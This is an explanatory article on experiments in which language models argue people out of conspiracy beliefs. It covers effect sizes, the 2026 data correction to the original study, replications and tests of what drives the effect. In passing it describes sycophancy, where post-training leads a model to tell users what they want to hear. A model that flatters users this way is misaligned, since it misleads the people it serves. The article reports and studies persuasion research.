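# Whether AI dialogue can shift entrenched conspiracy, political and moral beliefs

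## Entrenched beliefs and how persuasion is measured

In a debunking dialogue, an AI system uses evidence to argue against a belief that a person has just stated. The system is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Interest in these dialogues dates mostly from 2024, when *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand) reported that a typed conversation of about eight minutes lowered people's confidence in conspiracy theories they already held. Researchers have since tried similar conversations on political opinions and moral judgements.

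That work raises the question of whether conversation with an AI can shift firmly held beliefs and, if so, whether it would also work on a committed ruler. A committed ruler here is a person or small group with lasting, largely unchecked power and a firm ideology, whose values might otherwise stay fixed for a very long time. The experiments all studied ordinary volunteers, so any conclusion about rulers is an inference, and possibly a weak one.

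A belief is entrenched when its holder is confident of it, cares about it and has long heard arguments against it. Researchers can measure each of these. In two later experiments reported in *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked people how sure they were of a conspiracy theory (from 0 to 100) and how important it was to their view of the world (from 0 to 8). In one of the experiments, they also asked whether people had heard many arguments against it. Someone can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, a person can be 95% sure that Lee Harvey Oswald had help in killing President Kennedy but hardly ever think about it.

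### Four kinds of belief

A factual belief is a claim about how the world is, for instance that the US government staged the 1969 moon landing. Conspiracy theories are factual beliefs, since each explains an event as the secret work of powerful, malevolent plotters. Evidence can count directly against a factual belief, but conspiracy theories are partly protected from it. Douglas, Sutton and Cichocka (2017) point out in *The Psychology of Conspiracy Theories* that a theory that includes a cover-up can explain away missing evidence and imply that anyone who argues against it is part of the plot.

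A policy opinion is a view about what a government should do, such as "the state should spend less on welfare". It usually combines factual beliefs (what welfare costs and what it does for the people who get it) with a view of what matters. A moral judgement says that an act or practice is right or wrong, such as "eating meat is wrong". An ultimate value is something a person cares about for its own sake, such as the greatness of the nation, even above the happiness of anyone living in it. Psychologists call such a value sacred when a person refuses to trade it for money or other ordinary goods.

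Correcting a person's factual beliefs may not change the opinions based on them. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) describes two earlier experiments on American welfare policy. In one, researchers gave Illinois residents relevant facts, and their opinions did not change. In the other, they asked students what share of the national budget went to welfare and what share should, then immediately told them the true figure. This blunter approach did change opinions. *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) describes a common way that people accept a fact without changing sides, which is to assign blame for it in line with their politics.

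Ultimate values differ even more from conspiracy beliefs, because no fact directly contradicts them. A person might still revise one after noticing that it conflicts with something else they care about, or that it rested on a factual mistake. But success in reducing belief in moon-landing conspiracy theories is only weak evidence that the same method would change ultimate values.

### Language models, prompts and post-training

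A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large mathematical formula with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in text and predicts the next word, or more precisely the next fragment of a word. Its developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing. The training procedure compares the network's predictions with the real text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right words more likely. To write an answer, the program predicts a word, adds it to the text and predicts again.

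After pretraining, a model continues text well but is an unreliable assistant. Developers make it more reliable through post-training, in which they train it further on examples of good answers and on scores that people or other models give its attempts, until it usually answers in the preferred way. Much of a model's manner comes from post-training, including how readily it disagrees with a user. If raters reward agreement, the model drifts towards telling users what they want to hear, a tendency known as sycophancy.

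A system prompt is a set of standing instructions, written in ordinary language, that the model's operator places before the user's first message. It doesn't change the numbers inside the network. In the 2024 experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4 Turbo this way to "very effectively persuade" each participant to give up the theory, and gave it that participant's own reasons and initial rating.

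An operator can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but retraining a model takes data, computing power, expertise and access to its weights. The two methods therefore offer very different degrees of control to anyone who dislikes what a model tells them.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Costello and colleagues use a design typical of research on conspiracy beliefs. Each participant describes, in their own words, a conspiracy theory they find convincing and explains why. A language model condenses the answer into one statement, which becomes the participant's focal belief. The participant then rates it on a slider from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). The researchers exclude anyone who rates it below 50, since they do not hold the belief.

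A computer then randomly assigns participants to two groups. The treatment group discusses the focal belief with the model, while the control group chats with it about something unrelated, such as firefighters or whether cats make better companions than dogs. Everyone then rates the original statement again. With enough people, random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and other traits, including those that weren't measured. If their final ratings differ by more than chance would produce, the conversation about the belief is the likely cause.

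The control group also corrects for regression to the mean. People's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, so a study that admits only those who score 50 or more will include some whose rating is higher than usual that day. Their next rating will tend to be lower whatever happens in between. This affects both groups equally, so comparing them removes the effect.

Some experiments don't ask participants to rate their beliefs beforehand. Nyhan and Reifler asked only afterwards because they expected people to stick close to their first answer, which would hide any change. But O'Mahony, Brassil and colleagues (2023) note in *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories* that without a first rating, researchers can't check whether the groups started with similar levels of belief.

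An invented example shows how the numbers work. Suppose both groups start with an average rating of 80. After the conversations the treatment group averages 68 and the control group 79. The treatment group fell by 12 points, but 1 of those would have gone anyway, so the effect is 11 points. Suppose also that the ratings have a standard deviation of 15, which is a measure of how widely individuals scatter around the average. Dividing the effect by that spread gives the standardised effect, usually written *d*:

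*d* = (12 − 1) / 15 = 11 / 15 ≈ 0.73

The division lets researchers compare studies that used different scales. Psychologists conventionally call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this one counts as fairly large. Yet the average participant finishes at 68, well above the midpoint, and still thinks the theory is probably true.

The same 11 points would give a *d* of only 0.44 if the spread were 25. A study that admits only believers uses just the upper part of the scale, so its ratings will usually vary less than those of the general public, and the same shift in points will produce a larger *d*. A report could also describe the example as a 15% fall in belief, since 12 is 15% of 80. All these figures describe the same result, so it helps to know which one a headline uses.

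Averages also hide how the change was distributed. An average fall of 12 points could mean that everyone became slightly less sure, or that a fifth of the group dropped by 60 points and abandoned the theory while the rest didn't change. With 400 people in each group and a standard deviation of 15 points, chance alone would give the 11-point estimate a margin of error of about 2 points either way.

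To find out whether a change lasts, researchers contact the same people again days or months later. If the treatment group in the example had risen back to 72 after two months while the control group stayed at 79, the gap would be 7 points, and about 64% of the effect would remain. Dropouts can bias this measurement, because people who were annoyed by the conversation may be more likely to ignore the second invitation.

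All of these measurements rely on self-reports. Participants may give the answers they think the researchers want, or may answer to support their side rather than to report what they believe. Nyhan reviews evidence that bears on the second possibility, from experiments that paid people for correct answers to factual questions. Payment reduced false answers only modestly on the most prominent disputes, which suggests that most people who give those answers believe them.

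### What researchers expected before 2024

Corrections had mixed results, depending largely on where the false belief came from. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis, pooled the results of experiments that gave people misinformation and then corrected it. The corrections had large effects, with *d* between 1.14 and 1.33, but the beliefs had little time to become entrenched. Even in these experiments, corrections worked less well when people had come up with their own reasons for the false claim, which long-standing believers have had years to do.

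The figures are much lower for beliefs that people already hold. *Fact-Checking* (2020) pooled studies of political fact-checks covering 20,963 people and found an average *d* of 0.29, with weaker results where the correction conflicted with existing beliefs and ideology. O'Mahony and colleagues reviewed 25 studies on conspiracy beliefs and found a successful change in 21 of 48 comparisons. Rational counterarguments had effects between 0.13 and 0.27. The largest effect, 1.3, came from giving people factual rebuttals before they encountered the conspiracy theory, so it doesn't apply to people who already believe it.

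Lukasz Stasielowicz, a psychologist at the University of Salzburg, later pooled 56 samples with 27,996 participants in *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* and found an average effect of 0.16. In the invented example, that would be a fall of about two and a half points. Stasielowicz rated 82% of the studies at high risk of bias. In *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work*, Dolan (2026) attributes much of this problem to the fact that people who read arguments against a conspiracy theory can easily tell what the study is for. Most of the studies also measured belief only immediately after the intervention.

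A more alarming idea was that corrections could strengthen the false beliefs they target, which Nyhan and Reifler named the backfire effect. In autumn 2005 they had 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news article about a speech in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some students read a version that also described the Duelfer Report, which found that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read this correction agreed that Iraq had possessed such weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among other students, agreement was 13% with the correction and 22% without it.

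The striking jump came from only 33 conservatives, though the proposed mechanism was plausible. People who argue hard in their heads against an unwelcome fact may end up with more reasons for their view than they started with. But when the two researchers ran a simplified version of the experiment in spring 2006, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe the weapons had existed. Other political scientists then tested for backfire on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 participants, and found no correction that produced it. Nyhan now describes the effect as extremely rare and complains that journalists and scholars made far too much of the original result.

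Nyhan has a simpler explanation for why false beliefs survive. Corrections help a little, but their effect fades, and they seldom reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 US election, only 3% of those who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. Meanwhile, politicians and sympathetic media keep repeating the false claim. When Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, belief that he was born in the United States rose at once but had fallen back to its earlier level by 2012. A debunking dialogue does reach the people who need it, at least in a study, but afterwards they return to the same news sources and friends.

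Conspiracy theories looked harder to shift than other false beliefs because people were thought to hold them to meet psychological needs. Douglas and colleagues group these needs into understanding events, feeling safe and in control, and thinking well of oneself and one's group. Refuting a belief that serves such a need leaves the need in place, so the believer still has a reason to hold on to the belief. Many psychologists added that people judge evidence by whether accepting it would threaten their standing in a group they value, which is known as identity-protective reasoning.

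The evidence for the needs theory is weaker than its influence suggests. *Reasons to Believe* (Biddlestone, Green and colleagues, 2024) combined 279 studies with 137,406 participants and found correlations of only 0.14 to 0.16 between the three families of motives and conspiracy belief. Squaring these correlations shows that each family can account for less than 3% of the variation in belief. Douglas and colleagues also found little evidence that conspiracy beliefs satisfy the needs. In several experiments, people felt less in control after reading conspiracy theories, although few of those participants were committed believers.

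Good evidence may still persuade people who have a motive for holding a belief. Two people who think the US government was behind the September 11 attacks may have different reasons for it, and a standard rebuttal will fail to address at least one person's reasons. Costello and colleagues suspected that many earlier corrections had failed because of this, so they used a language model to respond to the specific evidence each believer gave.

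## The 2024 conspiracy experiment and its 2026 correction

Costello and colleagues ran the first of their two main experiments over four days in January 2024. They recruited Americans through CloudResearch Connect, a service that pays people to take part in online studies, and set quotas to match the US census on age, gender, race and ethnicity.

Participants began by rating 15 well-known conspiracy theories. After they completed an unrelated task, the researchers asked each person to name a conspiracy theory they found "credible and compelling". On the next page, participants described the evidence that had first convinced them and how they reconciled it with the usual explanation of the same events.

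The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed each answer into one sentence for the participant to rate. Of the 1,055 people who reached this step, 72.2% qualified as believers. Another 20.6% either believed no conspiracy theory or described something that the model did not classify as one. The rest rated their own theory below 50 or received an inaccurate summary.

The researchers then randomly assigned 60% of the believers to the treatment group and 40% to the control group. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI. In the treatment group, the participant's written reasons opened the conversation, so the model's first reply addressed them. Three rounds of discussion followed. The model could not search the web, and its replies often ran to several hundred words, with lists and headings. Participants then rated the same sentence again, along with the 15 theories from the start. The session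 took about half an hour, and the researchers contacted people again 10 days and 2 months later.

The second experiment, with 2,286 Americans, was nearly the same. The researchers dropped the opening list of 15 theories because it might have made participants think of conspiracy theories and inflated the number of believers. They also disabled copy and paste so participants couldn't have a chatbot write their answers. This time 64.6% qualified as believers.

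### The results as published in 2024

In the first experiment, belief in the focal theory fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group (margin of error about 3 points, *d* = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (margin of error just over 2 points, *d* = 0.79). As a percentage of its initial level, belief fell by 21.4% and 19.4% in the treatment groups and by 1.0% and 2.9% in the control groups. News reports usually rounded the treatment figures to a 20% reduction. Both effects are much larger than the average *d* of 0.16 that Stasielowicz found for earlier attempts.

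Most participants nevertheless remained believers after hearing a rebuttal of their own stated reasons. In the first experiment, 27.4% of the treatment group finished below 50, the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The Greek newspaper To Vima carried an article stating that most participants in one such study had changed their minds and still held their new views two months later. That is true only if any drop in confidence counts as a change of mind. Costello was more careful when the paper came out, telling Axios that the method is "not a miracle cure" (*Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories*, 2024).

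The effect did not depend much on what the theory was about. Belief fell by 10.6 points among people who thought the 2020 presidential election was fraudulent and by 11.8 points among those with theories about COVID-19. The researchers sorted the theories into 12 topics and found a significant reduction in all but one. The effect was smaller, but still present, among people who called their theory extremely important to their worldview.

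The more surprising claim was that the change lasted. Average belief moved by less than a point between the end of the conversation and the 10-day follow-up, and it was essentially the same at 2 months. According to the 2024 paper, 14% of participants didn't complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original rating, an effect of 12.7 points remained.

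*Just the Facts* (Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower completion rate for the first follow-up, at 78.0% and 78.7% in the two groups, so more people dropped out than the earlier figure suggests. The two rates are almost identical, so there is little sign that people dropped out because the debunking conversation had annoyed them.

Only the first experiment included follow-ups, so the evidence for durability comes from fewer than 800 people. The two-month follow-up period was also fairly short. The effect of releasing Barack Obama's birth certificate wore off within about a year, and a similar slow decline could have begun here after the last follow-up.

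### Effects beyond the theory discussed

Costello and colleagues used the 15 theories that participants rated at the start to test whether doubt about one theory spread to others. They left out the focal theory if it was on the list. Average belief in the remaining theories fell by 3.05 points in the treatment group and rose by 1.64 points in the control group. Two months later, the treatment group's average was still 2.46 points below its starting level.

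Most people disbelieved many of the 15 theories to begin with, so their belief in those could not fall much. For theories that a participant had initially believed, belief fell by 9.4 points in the treatment group and 3.3 in the control group. Regression to the mean would produce a fall like the control group's. The difference between the groups was about 6 points, and it was still 5.3 points after two months. Perhaps people who saw why one piece of evidence was weak became warier of similar evidence elsewhere. But the spillover is much smaller than the direct effect, and a participant who believed several theories would usually have kept most of them.

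In the second experiment the researchers also asked people what they intended to do. Those who had discussed their theory were more willing to unfollow or ignore social media accounts that promoted it (a standardised effect of 0.39) and to ignore or argue with people who believed it (0.42). Their interest in protesting in support of the theory did not change significantly, but few participants had wanted to protest beforehand.

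To check whether the model had persuaded people with falsehoods, the researchers hired a professional fact-checker to assess 128 claims from example conversations on the 11 main topics. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false. This is a small sample from more than a thousand conversations. Even if the researchers had picked the claims at random, finding no false ones among 128 would be compatible with about 2% of the model's claims being false.

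A few participants, 1.2%, had named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments. The model had the same instruction to talk them out of it, but their belief did not fall detectably. This group was too small to measure the effect precisely, but the effect differed significantly from the effect on everyone else.

### The expression of concern

In February 2026 the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which publishes *Science*, awarded the paper the Newcomb Cleveland Prize. Four months later the journal attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper, a notice that warns readers of possible problems while the editors investigate.

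Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two faults. The article's screening rules, which determine whose answers count, did not match those in the code that produced the results. An error in merging code had also added rows to the public dataset that were spliced together from other data. Each row should hold one person's answers, so anyone who downloaded the dataset would have had trouble reproducing some of the published numbers.

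The authors had reported the problems to *Science* themselves and supplied a corrected analysis, and they said its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Costello said that none of the findings would change but declined to give details while the journal was evaluating the new analysis. By 13 June, Sina's *Science发文关切，数据出错但结论没变* (2026), a Chinese news report, was calling the affair a false alarm, which was premature because the only assurance at that point came from the authors.

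On 29 September 2026, the authors added corrected files to their public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, a total of 2,094. Of these, 2,044 rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The 2024 abstract reported 2,190 believers, including 774 in the first experiment.

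The new files include a table of people who had attempted the survey more than once, with the attempt selected for each. The correction also changes some of the statistics. The 2024 article described its main results as using robust standard errors, which allow for some groups of answers being more scattered than others when calculating margins of error. The original code used ordinary standard errors, and the corrected analysis does too. For protest intentions, the corrected analysis uses only the second of the two survey waves in the second experiment.

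The revised abstract keeps the main conclusions, including a reduction of about 20% that was still present two months later. A separate package on Zenodo, a public research repository, contains the detailed list of changes, the corrected figures and the code. The results above from the two 2024 experiments, including the effects of 16.8 and 12.3 points, are those published in 2024 from the uncorrected samples.

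The change in sample size gives a rough idea of how far the main result could have moved. The correction reduced the first experiment's sample by a net 26 people. If all 26 had been in the treatment group of about 464, and each person's belief had dropped by 80 points, removing them would reduce the effect by about 4 points, from 16.8 to roughly 13. Even under this extreme assumption, the effect remains large. This isn't a strict limit, because the correction may have added some people as well as removing others, but it makes the authors' claim that little changed easy to believe.

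Brendan Nyhan, the political scientist who helped name the backfire effect, told Retraction Watch that journals should rerun authors' code on the authors' data before accepting a paper, which could have caught these errors in 2024.

### Repeating the experiment

Collecting new data protects against a faulty dataset better than reanalyzing the old one. Nyhan said that he and his students at Dartmouth College had reproduced the results in two independent experiments. This is valuable because Nyhan had no part in the original work and has spent years documenting how little corrections usually achieve. However, he gave no figures, so his remark is evidence that the effect exists but not of how large it is.

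The original team has published a much fuller replication. In the second experiment of *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues assigned 336 believers to a debunking dialogue and 203 to a conversation on an unrelated topic. They used a newer model, GPT-5.2, and recruited almost equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. Average belief fell 14.6 points in the treatment group, from 80.5 to 65.9, and 1.4 points in the control group. Adjusted for initial belief, the difference was about 13 points (*d* = 0.88).

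Among participants who started above the midpoint, 23.1% of the treatment group ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. These figures are close to the 2024 results, and the errors in the 2024 files can't have affected them. People in the treatment group were somewhat more likely to quit before the final rating (5.1% against 2.4%), but the effect was still 12.5 points when the researchers counted everyone who quit as unchanged. They measured belief only straight after the conversation, so the replication doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

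Three members of the team also worked on Boissin, Costello and colleagues' *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (2025). In this experiment with 955 people, belief fell by a comparable amount when participants thought they were talking to a human expert.

Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, studied a very different group, the users of a public website called DebunkBot. The 2024 paper's authors opened the site when the paper came out so that anyone could argue with the model. More than 30,000 people had visited by January 2025, but the great majority left without finishing a conversation. Costello gave Dollman access to the data from those who finished and agreed to share their answers. Of these, 61% became less certain of the theory they had described, 23% did not change and 17% became more certain.

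Dollman subtitled the analysis a replication, but it can't show how much the conversations changed anyone's mind. The site had no control group, so some of the movement in both directions would have happened anyway. Many visitors also weren't believers. Dollman kept people who had rated their theory below 50, and 6% of the sample started and finished at 0. Others were plainly joking, including some who claimed to think birds aren't real. The most common pattern, at 9%, was to start and finish at 100. Some of those people were probably trolls and others committed believers, but the ratings can't be used to tell them apart.

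### The pooled estimate

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports that AI dialogues reduce conspiracy beliefs by an average of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials. The figure comes from *AI Trials Observatory*, a regularly updated review of randomised trials that Ben Tappin, Luke Hewitt and Kobi Hackenburg released in November 2026.

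The average effect of 0.45 is well below the original 1.15 and 0.79. Part of the gap may come from the choice of standard deviation, because believers' ratings are more spread out after the conversation than before it. In one group in *Just the Facts*, the standard deviation was 15.6 points before the conversation and 24.6 after it. Belief in that group fell by 10.9 points, which is 0.70 of the first standard deviation and 0.44 of the second. An average of 0.45 could therefore represent a change in points not much smaller than the original one. It could also mean that the method worked less well in other trials.

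The nine trials probably include some by the original team, in which case the pooled figure isn't fully independent confirmation. It is still nearly three times Stasielowicz's average for other ways of challenging conspiracy beliefs. It is also probably a better estimate of what a new trial would find than the first experiment alone, because first results that attract a lot of attention are often too high.

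### Were participants just being agreeable?

Participants who have just spent eight minutes hearing why a theory is wrong, and then see the same slider again, can easily guess what the researchers hope for, and some may move the slider to oblige them. The control group doesn't solve this problem, because its members faced no such pressure.

Costello and colleagues tested this indirectly in the first experiment of *Just the Facts* by telling 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. If participants were trying to please, making the aim explicit should have produced a larger fall. Belief fell by 9.1 points, which was not detectably different from the 10.9-point fall in the standard version. The test is weak, though, because people in the standard version would have worked out the aim from the model's first reply, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference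 of less than about 6 points.

Another version of the experiment gives better evidence on whether people were just trying to please the researchers. The model still told people that their theory was false and tried to persuade them, but it had instructions not to use facts or reasoned argument. Belief fell by only 3.8 points. The researchers' wishes were just as obvious as before, so a desire to please probably explains no more than about a third of the usual effect. It could explain more if people like to have a respectable reason before they give way, because the evidence might then have made it easier to be agreeable.

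The two-month follow-up is also some evidence that participants weren't just being polite, since they would have had to keep up the pretence long after the conversation. But some may have remembered their last answer and wanted to be consistent.

### Who takes part, and what they report

Participants signed up for these studies without knowing the subject, so they did not choose them out of an interest in conspiracy theories. But people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to read long replies and think about them. To test whether the result depended on attentive participants, Costello and colleagues repeated the 2024 experiment with people from Lucid, a supplier whose respondents mostly do commercial surveys and tend to be less attentive. Belief fell by 11.0 points more than in the control group (*d* = 0.53).

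The experiments still left out many people. In 2026, 56% of participants had a university degree, compared with 36% of American adults aged 25 and over, and participants were less likely to be Christian. The researchers also excluded anyone who wrote incoherent answers or failed attention checks. More importantly, the experiments provide little evidence about people who organise their lives around a conspiracy theory. According to the 2024 paper, nobody knew whether the dialogues would work on those who attend events or belong to groups devoted to one. Such people might not sit through the conversation.

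Another problem with the measure of belief is that the sentence participants rated often contained their own evidence as well as the theory. Someone might say that the government must have destroyed the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel can't melt steel. After learning that steel loses its strength well before it melts, they could lower their rating of that sentence and still believe that the government did it.

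Costello and colleagues checked for this by having the model leave the participant's evidence out of the sentence for 164 people, whose belief fell by 13.3 points. Another group rated their belief before writing out their evidence, in case the writing had affected the first rating, and their belief fell by 10.3 points. In the 2024 data, 303 people had a focal theory that closely resembled one of the 15 on the standard list, and their rating of that ready-made statement fell by 12.0 points more than the control group's. The change therefore seems to apply to the theory itself and not just to the supporting details.

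It is much less clear whether people then behave differently. The questions about unfollowing accounts and arguing with believers recorded only what participants expected to do, and participants answered them minutes after a conversation that had made the preferred answer fairly obvious. Neither the 2024 paper nor *Just the Facts* tracked what participants went on to read, post or tell their friends.

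## What in the conversation changes the belief, and whether it must be true

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why these conversations lower belief. The first is that evidence changes people's minds, since a language model has information on almost every conspiracy theory and can answer the particular reasons a believer gives. People may also see a chatbot as neutral and well informed, and so defer to whatever it tells them. A third possibility is that a patient, polite partner makes people less defensive. Finally, the survey questions themselves could produce most of the apparent fall in belief.

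How far the results might extend beyond conspiracy theories depends on why the conversations change beliefs. Evidence can correct factual mistakes, but it is less useful for changing ultimate values. If the effect depended on trusting the machine, it would disappear with anyone who distrusted it. An effect based on rapport would apply most widely, because a sympathetic conversation might help someone rethink a value as well as a fact.

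### Changing one feature at a time

Costello and colleagues ran the two experiments in *Just the Facts*, with 2,193 participants in total, to distinguish these explanations. In the first, 1,290 American believers each had one of eight versions of the conversation with GPT-4. The standard version copied the 2024 conversation, and each of the others changed one feature. If belief falls much less without a feature, that feature is part of the cause.

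| Version | What the researchers changed | People | Average fall in belief, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing | 333 | 10.9 (8.7 to 13.1) |
| No evidence | The model had to persuade without facts or reasoned argument | 129 | 3.8 (1.4 to 6.3) |
| Inform only | The model had to describe the evidence, with no instruction to persuade | 127 | 11.6 (7.9 to 15.3) |
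| Short replies | The model had to keep its replies as short as it could | 137 | 13.8 (9.6 to 18.1) |
| Debate | Participants heard that they would be debating the AI | 131 | 11.9 (8.0 to 15.7) |
| Disclosed aim | Participants heard that the AI would try to change their minds | 132 | 9.1 (5.7 to 12.5) |
| General statement | The sentence that participants rated left out their own evidence | 164 | 13.3 (9.7 to 16.9) |
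| Early rating | Participants rated their belief before writing out their evidence | 137 | 10.3 (6.8 to 13.8) |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the standard one. In that version, GPT-4 used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling instead. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of September 11. It made an average of 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

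Of the people who started above the midpoint of the scale, 5.7% ended below it after a conversation without evidence, compared with 16.5% after the standard conversation. Ratings fell by an average of 3.8 points after the conversation without evidence, but this probably overstates its effect, because the first experiment had no control group and ratings tend to drop slightly without any debunking.

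When the researchers asked the model only for accurate information about the evidence, belief fell about as much as in the standard version, which instructed it to persuade. The two versions were similar in practice, since an accurate account of the evidence for a false theory also rebuts it. Presenting the conversation as a debate made no detectable difference either, which is some evidence that people can change their minds without feeling they are on the same side as the AI.

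Asking the model for short replies cut its output from 1,226 words per conversation to 588, and its factual claims from about 26 to 18. Belief still fell at least as much, so the standard replies don't seem to work by giving people more information than they can answer. In experiments on political opinions, however, supplying more facts was more persuasive. Conspiracy theories may differ because they often rest on a few specific mistakes, and one good answer to each might be enough.

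To examine rapport more directly, the researchers had another model rate GPT-4's opening messages for 16 persuasive tactics, which they combined into five groups. The version without evidence scored almost the same on rapport as the standard version, but its effect was about two-thirds smaller. The inform-only version scored 1.4 standard deviations lower than the standard version on rapport and about the same on factual rebuttal, and its effect was not detectably smaller. Differences in rapport therefore can't explain why the version without evidence worked so much worse than the rest.

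Conversations within the same version followed a similar pattern. Belief fell by an extra 4.9 points when the opening message contained one standard deviation more factual rebuttal. Citing sources and experts was associated with an extra drop of 3.2 points, while rapport, storytelling and appeals to empathy had no detectable association with the change in belief. These are only correlations. A theory that makes many checkable claims gives the model more to rebut, and may also be easier to abandon for other reasons.

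Participants' explanations matched these ratings. Most of those who became less confident credited the model's facts and logic, and far fewer mentioned its expertise or trustworthiness. Those who weren't persuaded complained of too little depth or evidence, and some thought the AI was biased. These explanations add only modest support, because people can be wrong about why they changed their minds, and it is flattering to say that the facts convinced you.

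The measurement explanation does badly, since neither change to the rating procedure (the last two rows of the table) reduced the effect.

### What these experiments could have missed

Most of the comparisons in the first experiment could reliably detect only large differences. Each had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. They could easily have missed a feature responsible for a quarter of the effect. The results for the version that disclosed the AI's aim, for example, are compatible with a loss of about half the effect or with a small gain.

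The same researchers later estimated, for each of the six altered versions that kept the evidence, at least a 97% probability that it retained at least half of the standard effect. On average, these versions reduced belief by 0.6 points more than the standard version, with a margin of error from 2.1 points less to 3.3 points more. If appearing neutral or friendly were usually essential, the average reduction should have been much smaller.

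Removing features one at a time can also hide causes that substitute for each other. If people listen when the AI seems either friendly or neutral, removing only one of these qualities would have little effect, because the other would remain. Costello and colleagues did not remove several features together, so they can't rule this out.

The instructions for the version without evidence removed facts, sources, logical criticism and alternative explanations all at once, so any of these might matter most. Every debunking conversation also addressed the participant's own theory and reasons, and no version used a generic rebuttal for comparison. *Just the Facts* therefore doesn't test whether earlier corrections failed because they were generic.

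In the second experiment, people who said they had already heard many arguments against their theory changed about as much as everyone else. The debunking effect was 12.4 points among those who reported a lot of previous exposure and 13.8 among those who reported little, a difference that chance could easily produce. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence explanation, because people who have heard more arguments should have less to learn from the model. Costello and colleagues suggest that the earlier arguments may have been too general to address these people's own reasons. The result is encouraging for anyone hoping to shift entrenched beliefs, although the measure relied on people's memory of past arguments.

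People's opinion of those past arguments seemed to matter more. The effect was 9.4 points among participants who felt strongly that the counterarguments they had heard were weak, compared with 16.4 points among those at the other end of the scale. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak, and there are at least two possible explanations for it. Some people in the first group may have held theories that really are harder to refute, while others may dismiss any argument against their view.

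### A single message, or only questions

The second experiment tested whether a conversation is necessary. Costello and colleagues had 364 people read a single message from GPT-5.2 that answered the reasons they had written down, with no chance to reply. Belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 after the full dialogue. After adjusting for the control group, the single message had about 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a margin of error from 58% to 101%.

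The back-and-forth may therefore add something, but most of the change happens without it. This is further evidence against rapport as the explanation, since rapport has little time to develop in one message. A letter or briefing paper might also have much of the effect of a debunking dialogue if its author knew the reader's reasons for the belief. Of the people given the single message, 0.8% quit before the final rating, compared with 5.1% of those in the dialogue.

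The opposite approach keeps the conversation and leaves out the facts. Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024), in *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks*, tried this with a sample of 2,036 Americans. Street epistemology means asking people how they came to believe something and how reliable that route was, without arguing against them. A chatbot that could do this for any belief would be more widely useful than one that needs facts, since people can examine their reasons for holding a value in the same way.

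Of the conspiracy theories each participant had rated at least 6 out of 10, the researchers chose the one rated closest to 8. Some participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons and then their doubts. Others typed a list of doubts, or a list of reasons in favour. Belief fell in all three groups, with no statistically significant differences between them. Another group listed doubts about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, and their belief in the conspiracy theory fell about as much.

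Surprisingly, belief in a theory fell as much among people who listed reasons for it as among those who listed doubts. One explanation from psychology is that people overestimate how well they understand things until they try to explain them. But the experiment had no untreated group, and the researchers had picked beliefs with high ratings, so regression to the mean could have lowered the second rating in every group.

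In *Just the Facts*, people who rated their conspiracy theory before writing out their evidence gave it an average of 82.5, and those who rated it afterwards gave it 80.5, a difference small enough to be chance. Writing down one's reasons seems to change little by itself. Meyer and colleagues found no significant fall in belief among the third of participants most inclined to see conspiracies behind events, or among those who said it was extremely important to them that their view was accurate. The evidence that questions without facts change beliefs is therefore weak so far, at least for the people whose beliefs are hardest to change.

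### Trust in the machine

Trust in AI appears to help people change their minds, but sceptics of AI still move by a large amount. Costello and colleagues combined the second experiment in *Just the Facts* with the two from 2024, for a total of 2,594 people who had reported before the conversation how much they trusted technologies like ChatGPT. The debunking effect was 10.7 points for people whose trust was one standard deviation below average and 17.4 points for those one standard deviation above.

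This comparison can't show that trust causes the difference, because people who trust AI may also be more open-minded or less suspicious in general. A better test keeps the conversation the same and changes who participants think they are talking to. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes such an experiment. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some participants as an AI and to others as an expert, and also varied whether it wrote in a more human style.

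Neither the label nor the style made a significant difference. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points on average, and belief in other poorly supported claims, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5. The deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45% later described their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

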